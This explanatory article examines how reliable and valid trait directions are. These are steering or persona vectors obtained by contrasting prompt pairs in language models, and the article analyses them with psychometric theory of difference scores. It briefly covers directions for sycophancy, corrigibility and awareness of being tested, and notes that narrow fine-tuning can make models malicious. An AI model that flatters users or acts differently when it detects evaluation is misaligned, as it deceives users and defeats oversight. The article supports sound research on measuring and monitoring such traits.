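# How reliable and valid are trait directions derived from contrasting prompt pairs?

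## What is a trait direction, and what would make it reliable or valid?

A trait direction is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that researchers associate with a trait of its behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), honesty, or awareness of being tested. To find one, researchers run the model on text that shows the trait and on text that does not, record its internal state in both cases, and subtract one average from the other. Papers on controlling models usually call the result a steering vector, papers on personality a persona vector, and papers on detection a probe direction, but the arithmetic is nearly the same in all of them. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes this subtraction as the most widely used way to compute a steering vector.

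Researchers name the direction after a trait and use it as a measuring instrument, so it can be judged by the same standards psychologists apply to a questionnaire. It is reliable if a second measurement would agree with the first, and valid if the number reflects the trait it is named after.

### Activations and layers

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a language model looks up a list of numbers for each one. Each list then passes through a stack of processing stages called layers. Every layer revises the list with information from other tokens, so the numbers for "bank" come to differ between a text about rivers and a text about loans (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). An activation is the list for one token after one layer. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the Meta model in Braun's experiments, has 32 layers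 and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers.

An activation with two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a space we can't draw, but lengths, angles and averages work the same way. Many interpretability researchers think that models encode concepts as directions in this space. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) presents a view in which an activation's position along such a direction reflects how salient the concept is at that point in the processing.

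Researchers disagree about how far this holds. Braun distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts correspond approximately to directions, from a strong version, in which nearly all do. Braun considers the strong version almost certainly false for current architectures. This matters because the subtraction returns a direction whenever the two averages differ, even if the model has nothing like a single direction for the trait.

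### The formula, with a small example

Let h⁺ stand for an activation from a trait example and h⁻ for an activation from a no-trait example, all from the same layer. The difference of means is

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

and the trait score of any activation h is its projection onto v:

score(h) = h·v / ‖v‖

Here h·v is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists), and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Geometrically, the formula gives the position where a perpendicular from h meets the line through v.

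Suppose a toy model has only two numbers per activation. Two sycophantic replies give (6, 5) and (4, 7), and two candid replies to the same questions give (1, 3) and (3, 1). Subtracting the candid mean, (2, 2), from the sycophantic mean, (5, 6), gives v = (3, 4), with length √(9 + 16) = 5. The first sycophantic reply scores (6×3 + 5×4)/5 = 7.6 and the second scores 8.0, while the candid replies score 3.0 and 2.6. A new reply at (4, 2) would score 4.0, which is below the halfway point between the two groups, 5.3, so on this measure it looks more candid than sycophantic.

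A reply at (0, 5) would also score 4.0, even though its activation is quite different. Projection reduces the activation to one number and discards everything at right angles to v.

When the examples come in pairs, one can also subtract within each pair first and then average the differences. The pair differences here are (5, 2) and (1, 6), and their mean is again (3, 4). The mean doesn't show how much the two differences diverge in direction. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, is about 0.52, an angle of nearly 60 degrees.

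Papers compute the score slightly differently. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, a study of language models playing economic games, Sun and Zhang (2026) don't divide by ‖v‖, so every score is multiplied by ‖v‖. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes a version that measures from the midpoint of the two means, which would change the toy scores to 2.3, 2.7, −2.3 and −2.7. Neither choice changes the order of scores along one direction in one model. But the zero and unit of a trait score depend on the convention, so "4.0 units of sycophancy" can't be interpreted by itself.

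### Contrasting matched texts or answer letters

One family of recipes starts from texts that the researcher supplies in full. The best-known example comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They used multiple-choice questions with two options, one of which shows the behaviour of interest. One question informs the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. The trait is corrigibility, roughly a willingness to let developers change the system. The procedure runs as follows:

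1. Write the question out twice, ending once with the letter that matches the behaviour and once with the other letter.
2. Run the model over both versions and record the activation at the answer letter, at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the non-matching activation from the matching one.
4. Repeat for many questions and average the differences.

The model generates nothing at this stage. The design keeps everything except the final letter the same in both versions, so whatever the question contributes (its topic, length and style) should cancel in the subtraction. The letter's contribution does not cancel within a pair, and Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by whether they come from an "A" or a "B". That contribution should average out across pairs if the matching answer is "A" in half the questions and "B" in the other half. As a further check, they looked for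 activations that also separate by behaviour, and saw this begin about a third of the way through the layers.

Other researchers apply the same logic to whole sentences. For each of the Big Five personality traits, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences that express opposite ends of the trait but match in length, topic and structure. It takes the activation at the last token. To get low conscientiousness, it reverses the sign of the direction for high conscientiousness, which assumes that the model represents carelessness as the exact opposite of diligence.

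Directions for awareness of being tested usually come from contrasting a prompt that reads like an evaluation with one that reads like ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) computes its directions from an existing set of 204 contrasting prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, matches the prompts more closely, keeping the task text byte-for-byte identical and changing only the framing around it.

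Some methods called "difference of means" don't follow this recipe. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) points out that an influential method by Turner and colleagues uses the difference from a single pair, with no averaging, and that one by Zou and colleagues uses the leading principal component of the paired differences (the line along which they vary most) instead of their mean.

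### The persona-vector pipeline

Matched texts take a lot of work to write, and each new trait needs a new set. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced an automated pipeline for finding trait directions, which they called persona vectors. The pipeline starts from a description of the trait, and language models produce most of the other material. Several later papers reuse it. Sun and Zhang fully describe their version, which they applied to altruism in the model Qwen 2.5-7B.

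Sun and Zhang began with a one-sentence description of altruistic responses as ones that emphasise "benefiting other people, often at a cost or risk to the speaker". Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charitable giving and helping coworkers. They paired each dilemma with each of ten instructions, which made 500 combinations. Five instructions called for altruism and five for the opposite, such as an instruction to "prioritize self-interest and personal benefit". GPT-4.1-mini rated each response from 0 to 100 for altruism, and Sun and Zhang kept a pair only if the altruistic response scored at least 50 and its counterpart scored below 50. They fed the remaining responses back through Qwen, averaged the activations over all the tokens of each response, and took the difference of means. They worked mainly with layer 20 of the model's 28 layers.

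The method varies between papers. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the opposed instructions into system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and held back half of their forty questions to test the finished direction. *Persona Matters* (2026) also has the judge rate coherence, to exclude garbled responses. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so they replaced the system prompt with a description of a character named Alex and asked what Alex would do.

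The pipeline's advantage over answer letters is that the activations come from a model that is actually producing altruistic or sycophantic text, and at some length. But the two sides are no longer closely matched. A generous and a selfish answer to the same dilemma differ in nearly every word, and quite possibly in warmth and length too. Any such nuisance attribute becomes part of v if it differs on average between the two sides and is reflected in the activations. The judge does not prevent this, because it filters only for the presence of the trait and does not check for other differences.

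A trait direction also depends on what the no-trait prompts ask for. For forgiveness, Sun and Zhang used negative instructions that call for "accountability and natural consequences", so the resulting direction runs from accountability to forgiveness, rather than from indifference or spite to forgiveness. Their altruism results hint that this choice matters, because responses with no instruction scored about the same as responses under the selfish instructions. They suggest that either Qwen is self-interested by default or selfishness and altruism do not lie on one line in its activations.

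### What researchers use the directions for

The simplest use of a trait direction is to score texts. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) applies seven trait directions to responses in an advice setting. The impoliteness direction identified contemptuous responses with an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that a random contemptuous response would score higher than a random other response 98% of the time. The sycophancy direction, with its sign reversed, was meant to identify responses that push back against the user, but its AUROC was 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. A good result for one direction is therefore weak evidence that others in the same set are reliable. The paper treats its directions as "operational readouts" and not as independent psychological assessments.

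Researchers also use trait directions to compare models. According to Noël, researchers studying evaluation awareness usually measure how well a direction separates test prompts from ordinary ones in each model, report that figure as a property of the model, and correlate it with model size. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses persona vectors to audit openly available models by recording how each trait changes with the strength of steering.

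Trait directions also have uses in training. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors predict such personality shifts and help control them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues list filtering unsafe training data as another application.

A trait direction can also be used for steering, which adds a multiple of v to the activations while the model generates text. In the toy example, adding v once to the reply at (4, 2) moves it to (7, 6) and raises its score from 4.0 to 9.0. That rise follows from the arithmetic alone, so it is not evidence that steering works. The test is whether the model's output changes, and it often does. In the Dictator Game, where a player decides how much of $100 to give away, Sun and Zhang found that steering toward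 altruism raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55. Feng and colleagues found that the effect varied widely between traits. At their highest setting, steering raised carelessness, as scored by a judge, from 2.8 to 96.2 out of 100, but self-interest only from 7.7 to 20.8.

### Reliability and validity

A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg too high is reliable, because it shows the same number each time you step on it, but that number is wrong.

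Reliability loosely means consistency under repetition. Technically, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences among the things measured rather than from error. Suppose the scale also has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 kg. Among adults whose true weights have a standard deviation of 10 kg, the variance is 100 for real differences and 1 for error, so reliability is 100/101, or 0.99. If one person uses the same scale to track small changes over a week, with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg, the real variance is 0.25, the error variance is still 1, and reliability falls to 0.25/1.25, or 0.20. Reliability therefore depends on both the instrument and the things it has to tell apart. A direction that easily separates flattering replies from blunt ones could still be useless for ranking four models that flatter about equally.

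Validity concerns what the scores mean. Textbooks differ on whether a scale that is always 3 kg off is valid. The Center for Applied Linguistics' *What is the relationship between reliability and validity?* uses a scale that consistently shows the wrong weight as its example of an instrument that is reliable but not valid. Macmillan's *Measurements, accurate and inaccurate* calls a scale that reads 3 pounds too high inaccurate but still valid, because it does measure weight. Macmillan's reading is more useful for trait scores, because they have no natural zero and a constant error cancels out when one compares two of them.

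A more damaging kind of error stays the same each time the measurement is repeated. In their statistics textbook, Navarro and Foxcroft imagine someone stepping on a scale with a sack of potatoes. The scale gives the same reading each time, but that reading is well above the person's weight. If everyone held an identical sack, the scale could still be used to compare people's weights. If only some people held one, the ranking would depend partly on who had a sack. A sycophancy direction that also picks up a cheerful tone has the second problem. It scores cheerful texts too high, and measuring them again will not reveal the error.

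The professional standards for testing in the United States define validity as the degree to which theory and evidence support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. Shepard (2016) regards this definition as the consensus after a century of dispute. By this definition, a trait direction can be valid only for a particular interpretation and use. Evidence that its scores separate honest from dishonest answers in one model supports using them for that purpose, but doesn't automatically support the claim that one model is more honest than another. When the interpretation involves a trait like honesty, psychologists speak of construct validity. They check whether the scores agree with other measures of the same trait and are independent of measures of different traits.

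### The direction, the scores and the steering effect

The reliability of a trait direction can mean the reliability of the vector v, of the scores along it, or of the effects of steering with it, and these can differ.

One can check the vector by splitting the contrast pairs into two halves, computing a direction from each, and taking the cosine similarity between them. In the toy example, each half is a single pair and the similarity is the 0.52 found above. Real extractions often average over hundreds of pairs, which should reduce chance differences, though v is a difference between two averages and has error from both. Splitting the pairs tests only how the choice of pairs affects v. Wording the instructions differently or picking another layer could also change v's direction.

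Scores may hold up better than the vector does. Here are the four toy activations, scored along the full direction and along the direction from each pair alone:

| Activation | Full direction (3, 4) | Pair 1 only (5, 2) | Pair 2 only (1, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic (6, 5) | 7.6 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| Sycophantic (4, 7) | 8.0 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| Candid (1, 3) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Candid (3, 1) | 2.6 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

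All three directions score both sycophantic replies above both candid ones, so each has an AUROC of 1. They separate the two groups equally well, even though the single-pair directions are nearly 60 degrees apart. But those two directions rank the two sycophantic replies in opposite orders. A direction can therefore have a high AUROC even if its scores are an unreliable measure of how sycophantic a reply is.

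Directions can differ even more than this and still steer a model. Braun compared seven ways of prompting for the same behaviours and got distinct directions that steered about equally well overall. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from very early in a model's training, when their cosine similarity to the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, and these could still steer the finished model. Steering can also be erratic when the vector is held fixed, so that its own reliability is not in question. Braun cites work by Tan and colleagues in which a significant portion of inputs moved in the opposite direction from the one intended. Good scores do not guarantee a steering effect either. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) notes that a representation may be detectable without being usable for changing behaviour.

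A claim about a steering effect needs to specify the outcome measured, because the effect can differ between outcomes. When Sun and Zhang steered a model for altruism in a game about making amends, the judge's altruism ratings tripled, but the money offered rose by only half. When they steered for forgiveness in a trust game, the judge rated the model's language as more forgiving, but the model sent less money to the player who had wronged it.

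## Does subtracting one condition from another make the measurement unreliable?

Psychologists have worried for decades that scores made by subtraction may be unreliable. A pupil's gain over a school year, for example, is a posttest score minus a pretest score, and both scores contain error. Subtracting removes much of what the two tests have in common but keeps the error from both, so the gain can be much less reliable than either test. A trait direction also comes from a subtraction, so it might have the same problem.

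Subtracting one condition from another can make the measurement unreliable when researchers use the difference to rank models, texts or checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training). This is mostly not a problem when they estimate the average direction in a single model, where subtracting well-matched examples can make the estimate more precise.

### The classical result

Classical test theory, the traditional model of measurement error in psychology, starts from a simple assumption:

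observed score = true score + error

A person's true score is the average score they would get if they repeated the test endlessly. Errors average zero and are uncorrelated with true scores. In the simplest version of the theory, errors are also uncorrelated with each other.

Suppose pretest and posttest scores each have a variance of 100 across pupils, and both tests have a reliability of 0.9. Each variance then consists of 90 for true differences among pupils and 10 for error. Suppose also that pupils' true scores on the two tests correlate at 0.9, so those who start ahead mostly stay ahead. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so the true gains have a variance of 90 + 90 − 2 × (0.9 × 90) = 18. The errors don't covary, so their variances add up to 20. The reliability of the gain is therefore 18/(18 + 20), or 0.47.

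The general formula follows in the same way. Let both tests have an observed variance of 1 and a reliability of r, and let ρ be the correlation between true scores. The true variance of the difference is 2r(1 − ρ) and its error variance is 2(1 − r). These add up to 2(1 − ρr), so

reliability of the difference = r(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρr)

| Reliability of each test (r) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
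| 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

When ρ is 0.9, each test needs a reliability of about 0.96 before the reliability of the difference passes 0.7. If every pupil truly gains exactly 10 points, ρ is 1 and the reliability of the gain is zero, because any variation in the observed gains is error. A school could still estimate the average gain very well.

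### The dispute over difference scores

Besides their low reliability, gains were criticized because an error in the pretest enters the gain with its sign reversed, so a pupil who was unlucky on the pretest will tend to show a large improvement. Lord (1962), in *Elementary Models for Measuring Change*, discussed this regression effect using people's weights. Lord advised holding initial weight constant when looking for variables associated with weight gain, since otherwise one may find only variables associated with initial weight.

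Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, went further and argued that gain scores are rarely useful, however one adjusts them, and that people who ask about gains "would ordinarily be better advised to frame their questions in other ways". To compare two teaching methods, for instance, they would adjust posttest scores for pretest scores and compare the results, without computing a gain. They extended the argument to differences between any two variables. For example, some researchers had defined self-satisfaction as a person's rating of themselves minus the rating of their ideal self. Cronbach and Furby saw little reason to give the subtracted score a weight of exactly 1, and thought that anyone who claims such an index measures a construct has a considerable burden of proof.

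In *The Utilization of Unreliable Difference Scores*, Lord (1958) showed that a difference can be quite useful even when its reliability is very low by conventional standards, and calculated how often judgements about individual students would be correct at each level of reliability. In a simplified case where true differences and errors both follow a normal distribution and the average difference is zero, a difference with a reliability of 0.47 has the correct sign 74% of the time. At a reliability of 0.2, the sign is correct 65% of the time. That is too error-prone for deciding one student's future, but it could be good enough for choosing which of several hundred texts to read first.

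Later authors disputed the premise that differences are unreliable. According to the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*, Rogosa and Willett used algebra and a worked example in a 1983 paper to dispute the "standard myth" that difference scores are always unreliable. In *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, Williams and Zimmerman (1996) made three objections that were more specific.

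Noisier tests correlate less with each other, but textbook tables hold the *observed* correlation fixed when they show how the reliability of a difference falls as the tests get noisier. Take two tests with reliabilities of 0.9 and a true correlation of 0.8. Their observed correlation is 0.72, and the difference between them has a reliability of 0.64. If the reliability of each test drops to 0.8, the textbook method gives the difference a reliability of 0.29. But the observed correlation would also fall, to 0.64, which makes the reliability of the difference 0.44. Williams and Zimmerman therefore preferred a formula that uses the true correlation, like the one above.

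They also objected to the assumption of equal variances, which gives the difference its lowest reliability when the two tests are equally reliable. Teaching often changes the spread of pupils' scores as well as their average. If the standard deviation of the pretest were half that of the posttest, the difference in the first example would have a reliability of 0.72 instead of 0.47. But as the pretest's spread shrinks, ranking pupils by gain becomes nearly the same as ranking them by posttest score, so there is less reason to subtract the pretest.

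Finally, errors on the two tests may be correlated. If a pupil is tired for both, the subtraction partly cancels that error. An error correlation of 0.5 would reduce the error variance in the example from 20 to 10, which raises the reliability of the gain to 0.64. Cronbach and Furby had similarly distinguished "linked" scores, obtained under the same conditions, from independent ones, and expected differences between linked scores to usually be more reliable.

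None of this shows that difference scores are generally reliable. Williams and Zimmerman accepted that many are unreliable, and argued only that we can't infer this from the fact that they are differences. That seems right to me algebraically, so we have to measure how unreliable they are in practice.

### The reliability paradox

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, measured the reliability of seven well-known laboratory tasks. Across three studies, 154 undergraduates completed the same tasks in two sessions about three weeks apart. Most of the tasks yield a difference score. In the flanker task, for example, participants indicate the direction of a central arrow while the symbols around it point the same way (congruent) or the opposite way (incongruent). The score is the extra reaction time on incongruent trials. Participants in the first two studies did 240 trials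 in each condition, so their scores were based on many responses.

The table gives the retest reliability of each condition and of the difference between conditions. In the Stroop task, participants name the colour of a word's letters, which is harder when the word names another colour. In the Posner task, a cue indicates, correctly or incorrectly, where a target will appear. In the Navon task, participants identify the small letters that make up a large letter.

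| Measure | Easier condition | Harder condition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flanker, reaction time, study 1 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Flanker, reaction time, study 2 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Stroop, reaction time, study 1 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Posner, reaction time | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Navon, reaction time | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Flanker, errors, study 2 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Navon, errors | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

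Every difference in reaction time was less reliable than the two times that went into it, though the size of the loss varied enormously. The two rows for errors go the other way. Hedge and colleagues explain that people make few errors in the easy condition, so there is little variation to subtract and the difference mostly reflects errors in the hard one. (One participant with an extreme score also inflated the Navon figure, which falls to 0.74 without them.)

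These tasks produce average effects that replicate well. The Stroop effect, for example, had replicated in every attempt in a large multi-laboratory project. The paradox in the title is that an effect nearly everyone shows can be a poor way of telling people apart. Researchers favour tasks in which everyone responds similarly, because low variation makes an average effect easier to detect, but it also leaves few true differences by which to rank people.

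In the first study, the typical measurement error on the flanker task was 24 milliseconds for congruent trials, 32 for incongruent trials, and 15 for the difference between them. Subtraction made the score more precise, but it also removed most of the variation between people, many of whom are fast or slow at everything. Ignoring overall shifts between the sessions, the published figures imply that participants' true congruent times had a standard deviation of about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 12 for the true flanker effect. An error of 15 milliseconds is small relative to the variation in congruent times, but it is larger than the variation in the flanker effect.

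Hedge and colleagues warn against using raw reaction times instead of subtracting, because raw times include general speed, which the flanker task is not supposed to measure. Raw times also correlate with intelligence, among other things, and they are reliable partly because they include these other influences.

Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, argues that the paradox is not strictly a paradox, because people use "reliability" both for the amount of error and for the ratio of true variance to total variance. The power of a test for an average effect depends on the *sum* of true variance and error variance, while the reliability coefficient depends on their *ratio*, so neither can be inferred from the other. Psychologists had argued since the 1970s about whether reliability matters for power. Humphreys and Drasgow (1989), in *Some comments on the relation between reliability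 and statistical power*, objected that the statistical model used to show that reliability is irrelevant rarely suits psychological data. Krajcsi also points out that studies of the paradox often choose tasks that use difference scores, so nobody knows whether robust effects in general tend to be unreliable.

*Clarifying the reliability paradox* (Karvelis and Diaconescu, 2025) explains that low reliability weakens comparisons between two groups of people, such as patients and controls, although several authors had written that it doesn't matter for group comparisons. Researchers can still use an unreliable measure to show that one group responds differently in two conditions. But when they compare two groups, random error multiplies the standardised difference by the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.47, a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations would appear as 0.55.

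Better statistical models may improve reliability only to a limited extent. *Joint Cognitive Models Reveal Sources of Robust Individual Differences in Conflict Processing* (2026) reanalysed data from Hedge and colleagues and from another group, using a model of how people accumulate evidence before responding. Depending on the task, the correlation between sessions had a median of 0.31 to 0.55 for the general quality of evidence and 0.15 to 0.48 for the effect of conflict on that quality.

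### The average direction in one model

None of these psychometric papers deals with trait directions, so applying their equations to activations is an inference. *Beyond classical metrics* (2026) notes that in physics and engineering, reliability often means how consistently an instrument measures a quantity, whereas psychologists usually want to know how well scores distinguish individuals. The first meaning fits a researcher who extracts a sycophancy direction from one model, because they are estimating a single quantity, the difference between two average activations, and have no set of objects to rank. In the classical result, subtraction makes scores unreliable when it leaves too little true variation between objects, and here there is no such variation to lose.

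Cronbach and Furby, who were among the strongest critics of difference scores, reached the equivalent conclusion about people. They wrote that when a study estimates a treatment's average effect in one group, the difference between the two sample means is the best available estimate.

Pairing can also make the estimate better. Consider contrast pairs in which the same task text appears under two framings, and suppose as an approximation that the contributions to an activation simply add up. For task i,

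h⁺ᵢ = cᵢ + a + e⁺ᵢ

h⁻ᵢ = cᵢ + b + e⁻ᵢ

Here cᵢ is the task's contribution, a and b are the average contributions of the two framings, and the e terms are whatever is left, such as an unusual reaction to one framing of one task. Subtracting gives (a − b) + (e⁺ᵢ − e⁻ᵢ), which no longer contains cᵢ. Averaging over tasks then shrinks the contribution of the e terms.

Suppose four tasks give positions of 12, 23, 31 and 42 along an axis under the trait framing, and 10, 20, 30 and 40 under the other framing. The differences are 2, 3, 1 and 2, so the mean difference is 2 with a standard error of 0.41. If the same eight numbers had come from eight unrelated tasks, the mean difference would still be 2, but its standard error would be 9.0. Pairing makes the standard error 22 times smaller in this example because the tasks differ from each other far more than the framings do.

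Researchers who compare language models on tests already use this fact. The variance of a mean difference over n shared questions is

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

where A and B are the two models' scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that this can fall to zero if the scores are perfectly correlated, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to questions that come in clusters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) works through a case in which pairing cuts the variance by a third, and describes the gain as "free", since it requires no additional questions. The same formula applies if A and B are two framings in one model. A high correlation between conditions is what ruins a ranking of pupils by their gains, and it is also what makes the average gain easy to estimate.

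When researchers use cosine similarity to compare directions from two halves of the data, they compare the pattern across the thousands of numbers in each direction. The classical formula then applies again, with these numbers in place of the pupils. Now r is the similarity between the two halves' average activations for one condition, and ρ is the similarity between the true averages of the two conditions. If both are 0.99 and the errors are independent, the directions from the two halves will have a similarity of only about 0.50. The average activations look very stable mostly because of content that both conditions share, which the subtraction removes.

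Subtraction is still reasonable, because the stability of the unsubtracted averages, like that of raw reaction times, is little evidence about the trait. When pairs are well matched, the errors in the two averages are correlated and partly cancel. With a correlation of 0.9, the similarity between the halves rises from 0.50 to 0.91 without any more data. Adding pairs also helps, because it reduces the error in both averages.

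Measurements by Noël suggest that matching the two sides of a contrast closely can make the resulting direction much more consistent. When both sides used identical task text, the direction from a single task had a cosine similarity of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set. In another researcher's published contrast set, where the items vary in surface form, the similarity for a single item was only 0.138. Directions from halves of that set had a similarity of 0.931 with each other, so averaging over items made up for most of the consistency lost to looser matching.

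Some evidence also suggests that a difference of means is more reliable than the weights of a trained classifier. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split topics into halves and compared the two methods on the same activations. For English text in one model, using the last token, the halves agreed at 0.858 for the difference of means and 0.516 for the classifier. The figures were 0.708 and 0.298 in Hausa, and 0.105 and −0.016 in Yoruba, where the gap could easily be due to chance. So a difference of means can be unstable, as it was in Yoruba, but switching to a classifier didn't fix that.

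Pairing cancels only what both sides share, so any nuisance attribute that differs between the framings remains in a − b, and estimating a − b more precisely doesn't remove it. Pairs of generated responses probably benefit less than pairs of prompts because they have less in common. The number of pairs can also overstate the amount of independent evidence. Sun and Zhang's 500 combinations, for example, used only 50 dilemmas. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with a similar problem by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases to estimate error.

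### Ranking models, checkpoints and texts by a difference

Scoring texts along a fixed direction v gives each text one measurement, its projection onto v. These projections are not difference scores in the classical sense, even though v came from a subtraction.

The classical result applies when each object has its own two measurements and the researcher ranks the objects by the difference between them. For example, a researcher might rank texts by how much their scores rise when a test-like framing is added, or rank models by the difference between their average scores on evaluation prompts and on ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues' work on personality shifts during fine-tuning suggests another common case, in which the score is a model's position on a trait after training minus its position before.

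Suppose a researcher fine-tunes 20 models and measures the sycophancy of each one before and after, and the scores have the same properties as the pupils' tests, with a variance of 100, reliabilities of 0.9 and a true correlation of 0.9. If sycophancy rises by 8 points on average, the standard error is √(38/20), or 1.4, so the rise is clear. But the reliability of the individual changes is only 0.47. The researcher could confidently report that this kind of training increases sycophancy, but would have a weak basis for saying which model it affected most. A ranking of the models by how much they changed would be more reliable if training affected them very differently, because the true correlation between the before and after scores would then be lower.

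Reliability is easy to overestimate for language models because, unlike a pupil, a fixed model produces essentially the same activations each time it processes the same text. Repeating the measurement with the same prompts will therefore give almost perfect agreement, but the relevant error comes from the choice of prompts. Cronbach and Furby define the reliability of a difference as its correlation with an independently observed difference, which here means one from a fresh set of prompts. Within each set, using the same prompts before and after training usually helps, since a prompt that happens to raise the first score will probably raise the second too.

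The regression effect also applies to models. With a reliability of 0.9, a model that scores 20 points above average on one set of prompts should score about 18 above on another. If a researcher picks the most sycophantic models, trains them to be candid and measures them on new prompts, about 2 points of the improvement would have appeared without the training. Lord's remedy of holding the initial score constant works here, as does a control group of equally sycophantic models that don't receive the training.

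The reliability of a difference score also depends on what is being ranked. *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained from Nested Data* (Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough, 2025) analysed gains on a 25-item questionnaire for 1,517 students, who belonged to 89 teachers in 32 school districts. The reliability of the gain was highest for individual students, 0.58 for teachers' groups and 0.36 for districts. A district's average typically came from only about two teachers with about eight students each. When the analysis left out the teacher level, the district figure rose to about 0.7, because differences between teachers were counted as differences between districts.

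Models are similarly grouped, with checkpoints belonging to training runs and models to families. A study of four models has very little data about models, even if it uses thousands of prompts. Noël found that differences among models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in one widely used score.

An unreliable change score also makes differences between groups of models look smaller than they are, following the square-root rule from Karvelis and Diaconescu. This would affect, for example, a test of whether open-weight models change more during fine-tuning than proprietary ones.

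Some of the remedies take little extra work. Willett (1989) found that adding one or two more waves of measurement to a before-and-after design can greatly improve the reliability of measured individual change. Training runs often save many checkpoints, so researchers can fit a trend through them instead of relying on two. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise, and a real before-and-after difference would have to exceed it.

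Psychologists also increasingly check reliability before they test hypotheses. *Acute Caffeine Intake Does Not Modulate Active or Reactive Inhibition* (2026) reports the split-half reliability of every index and excludes three preregistered tasks from its hypothesis tests because their reliability was too low. Researchers could check a ranking of models in the same way, by computing every model's difference on each half of the prompts and seeing whether the two rankings agree.

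## Does repeating the extraction give the same direction?

Repeating the extraction usually gives a similar trait direction if the wording stays fixed and there are enough contrast pairs. A repeat can use new items (the questions or sentences that fill the prompts), a new random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), or new responses sampled from the model. High agreement between repeats mostly means that the researcher averaged over enough material. It is weak evidence that the direction represents the trait, because an error caused by the wording will be the same in every repeat.

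### How agreement grows with the number of pairs

Suppose that contrast pair i gives the difference

dᵢ = μ + eᵢ

where μ is the average difference over an endless supply of pairs with the same wording, and eᵢ is whatever is peculiar to that pair. Let S be the squared length of μ (the signal) and E the average squared length of the errors (the noise). Averaging n pairs leaves the signal unchanged and shrinks the noise to E/n, as long as the errors are independent.

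Now take two directions from separate sets of n pairs. Their dot product is S on average, because the errors in one set are unrelated to those in the other. Each direction has an average squared length of S + E/n. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths, so it is approximately

Rₙ = S / (S + E/n)

For a single pair, R₁ = S/(S + E), or signal over signal plus noise. Rewriting Rₙ in terms of R₁ gives

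Rₙ = nR₁ / (1 + (n − 1)R₁)

If R₁ is 0.1, the differences from two single pairs are nearly at right angles. Two directions from 10 pairs each would have a similarity of 1/1.9, or about 0.53, and two from 100 pairs each would reach 10/10.9, or about 0.92.

| R₁ | 10 pairs | 30 pairs | 100 pairs | 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
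| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. Psychologists use it to predict how much adding questions will improve a test's reliability. Here, contrast pairs replace questions. Rₙ is the agreement between two estimates, while the similarity between one estimate and μ is higher, at about √Rₙ.

The approximation works well if the noise spreads over many dimensions, because separate errors are then nearly at right angles to each other and to μ. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that in models with 2,560 to 4,096 numbers per activation, the cosine similarity of two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020. Noise in real activations is less evenly spread. If it were confined to 25 dimensions, the standard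 deviation would be 0.2, and any single comparison could be far from the formula's prediction.

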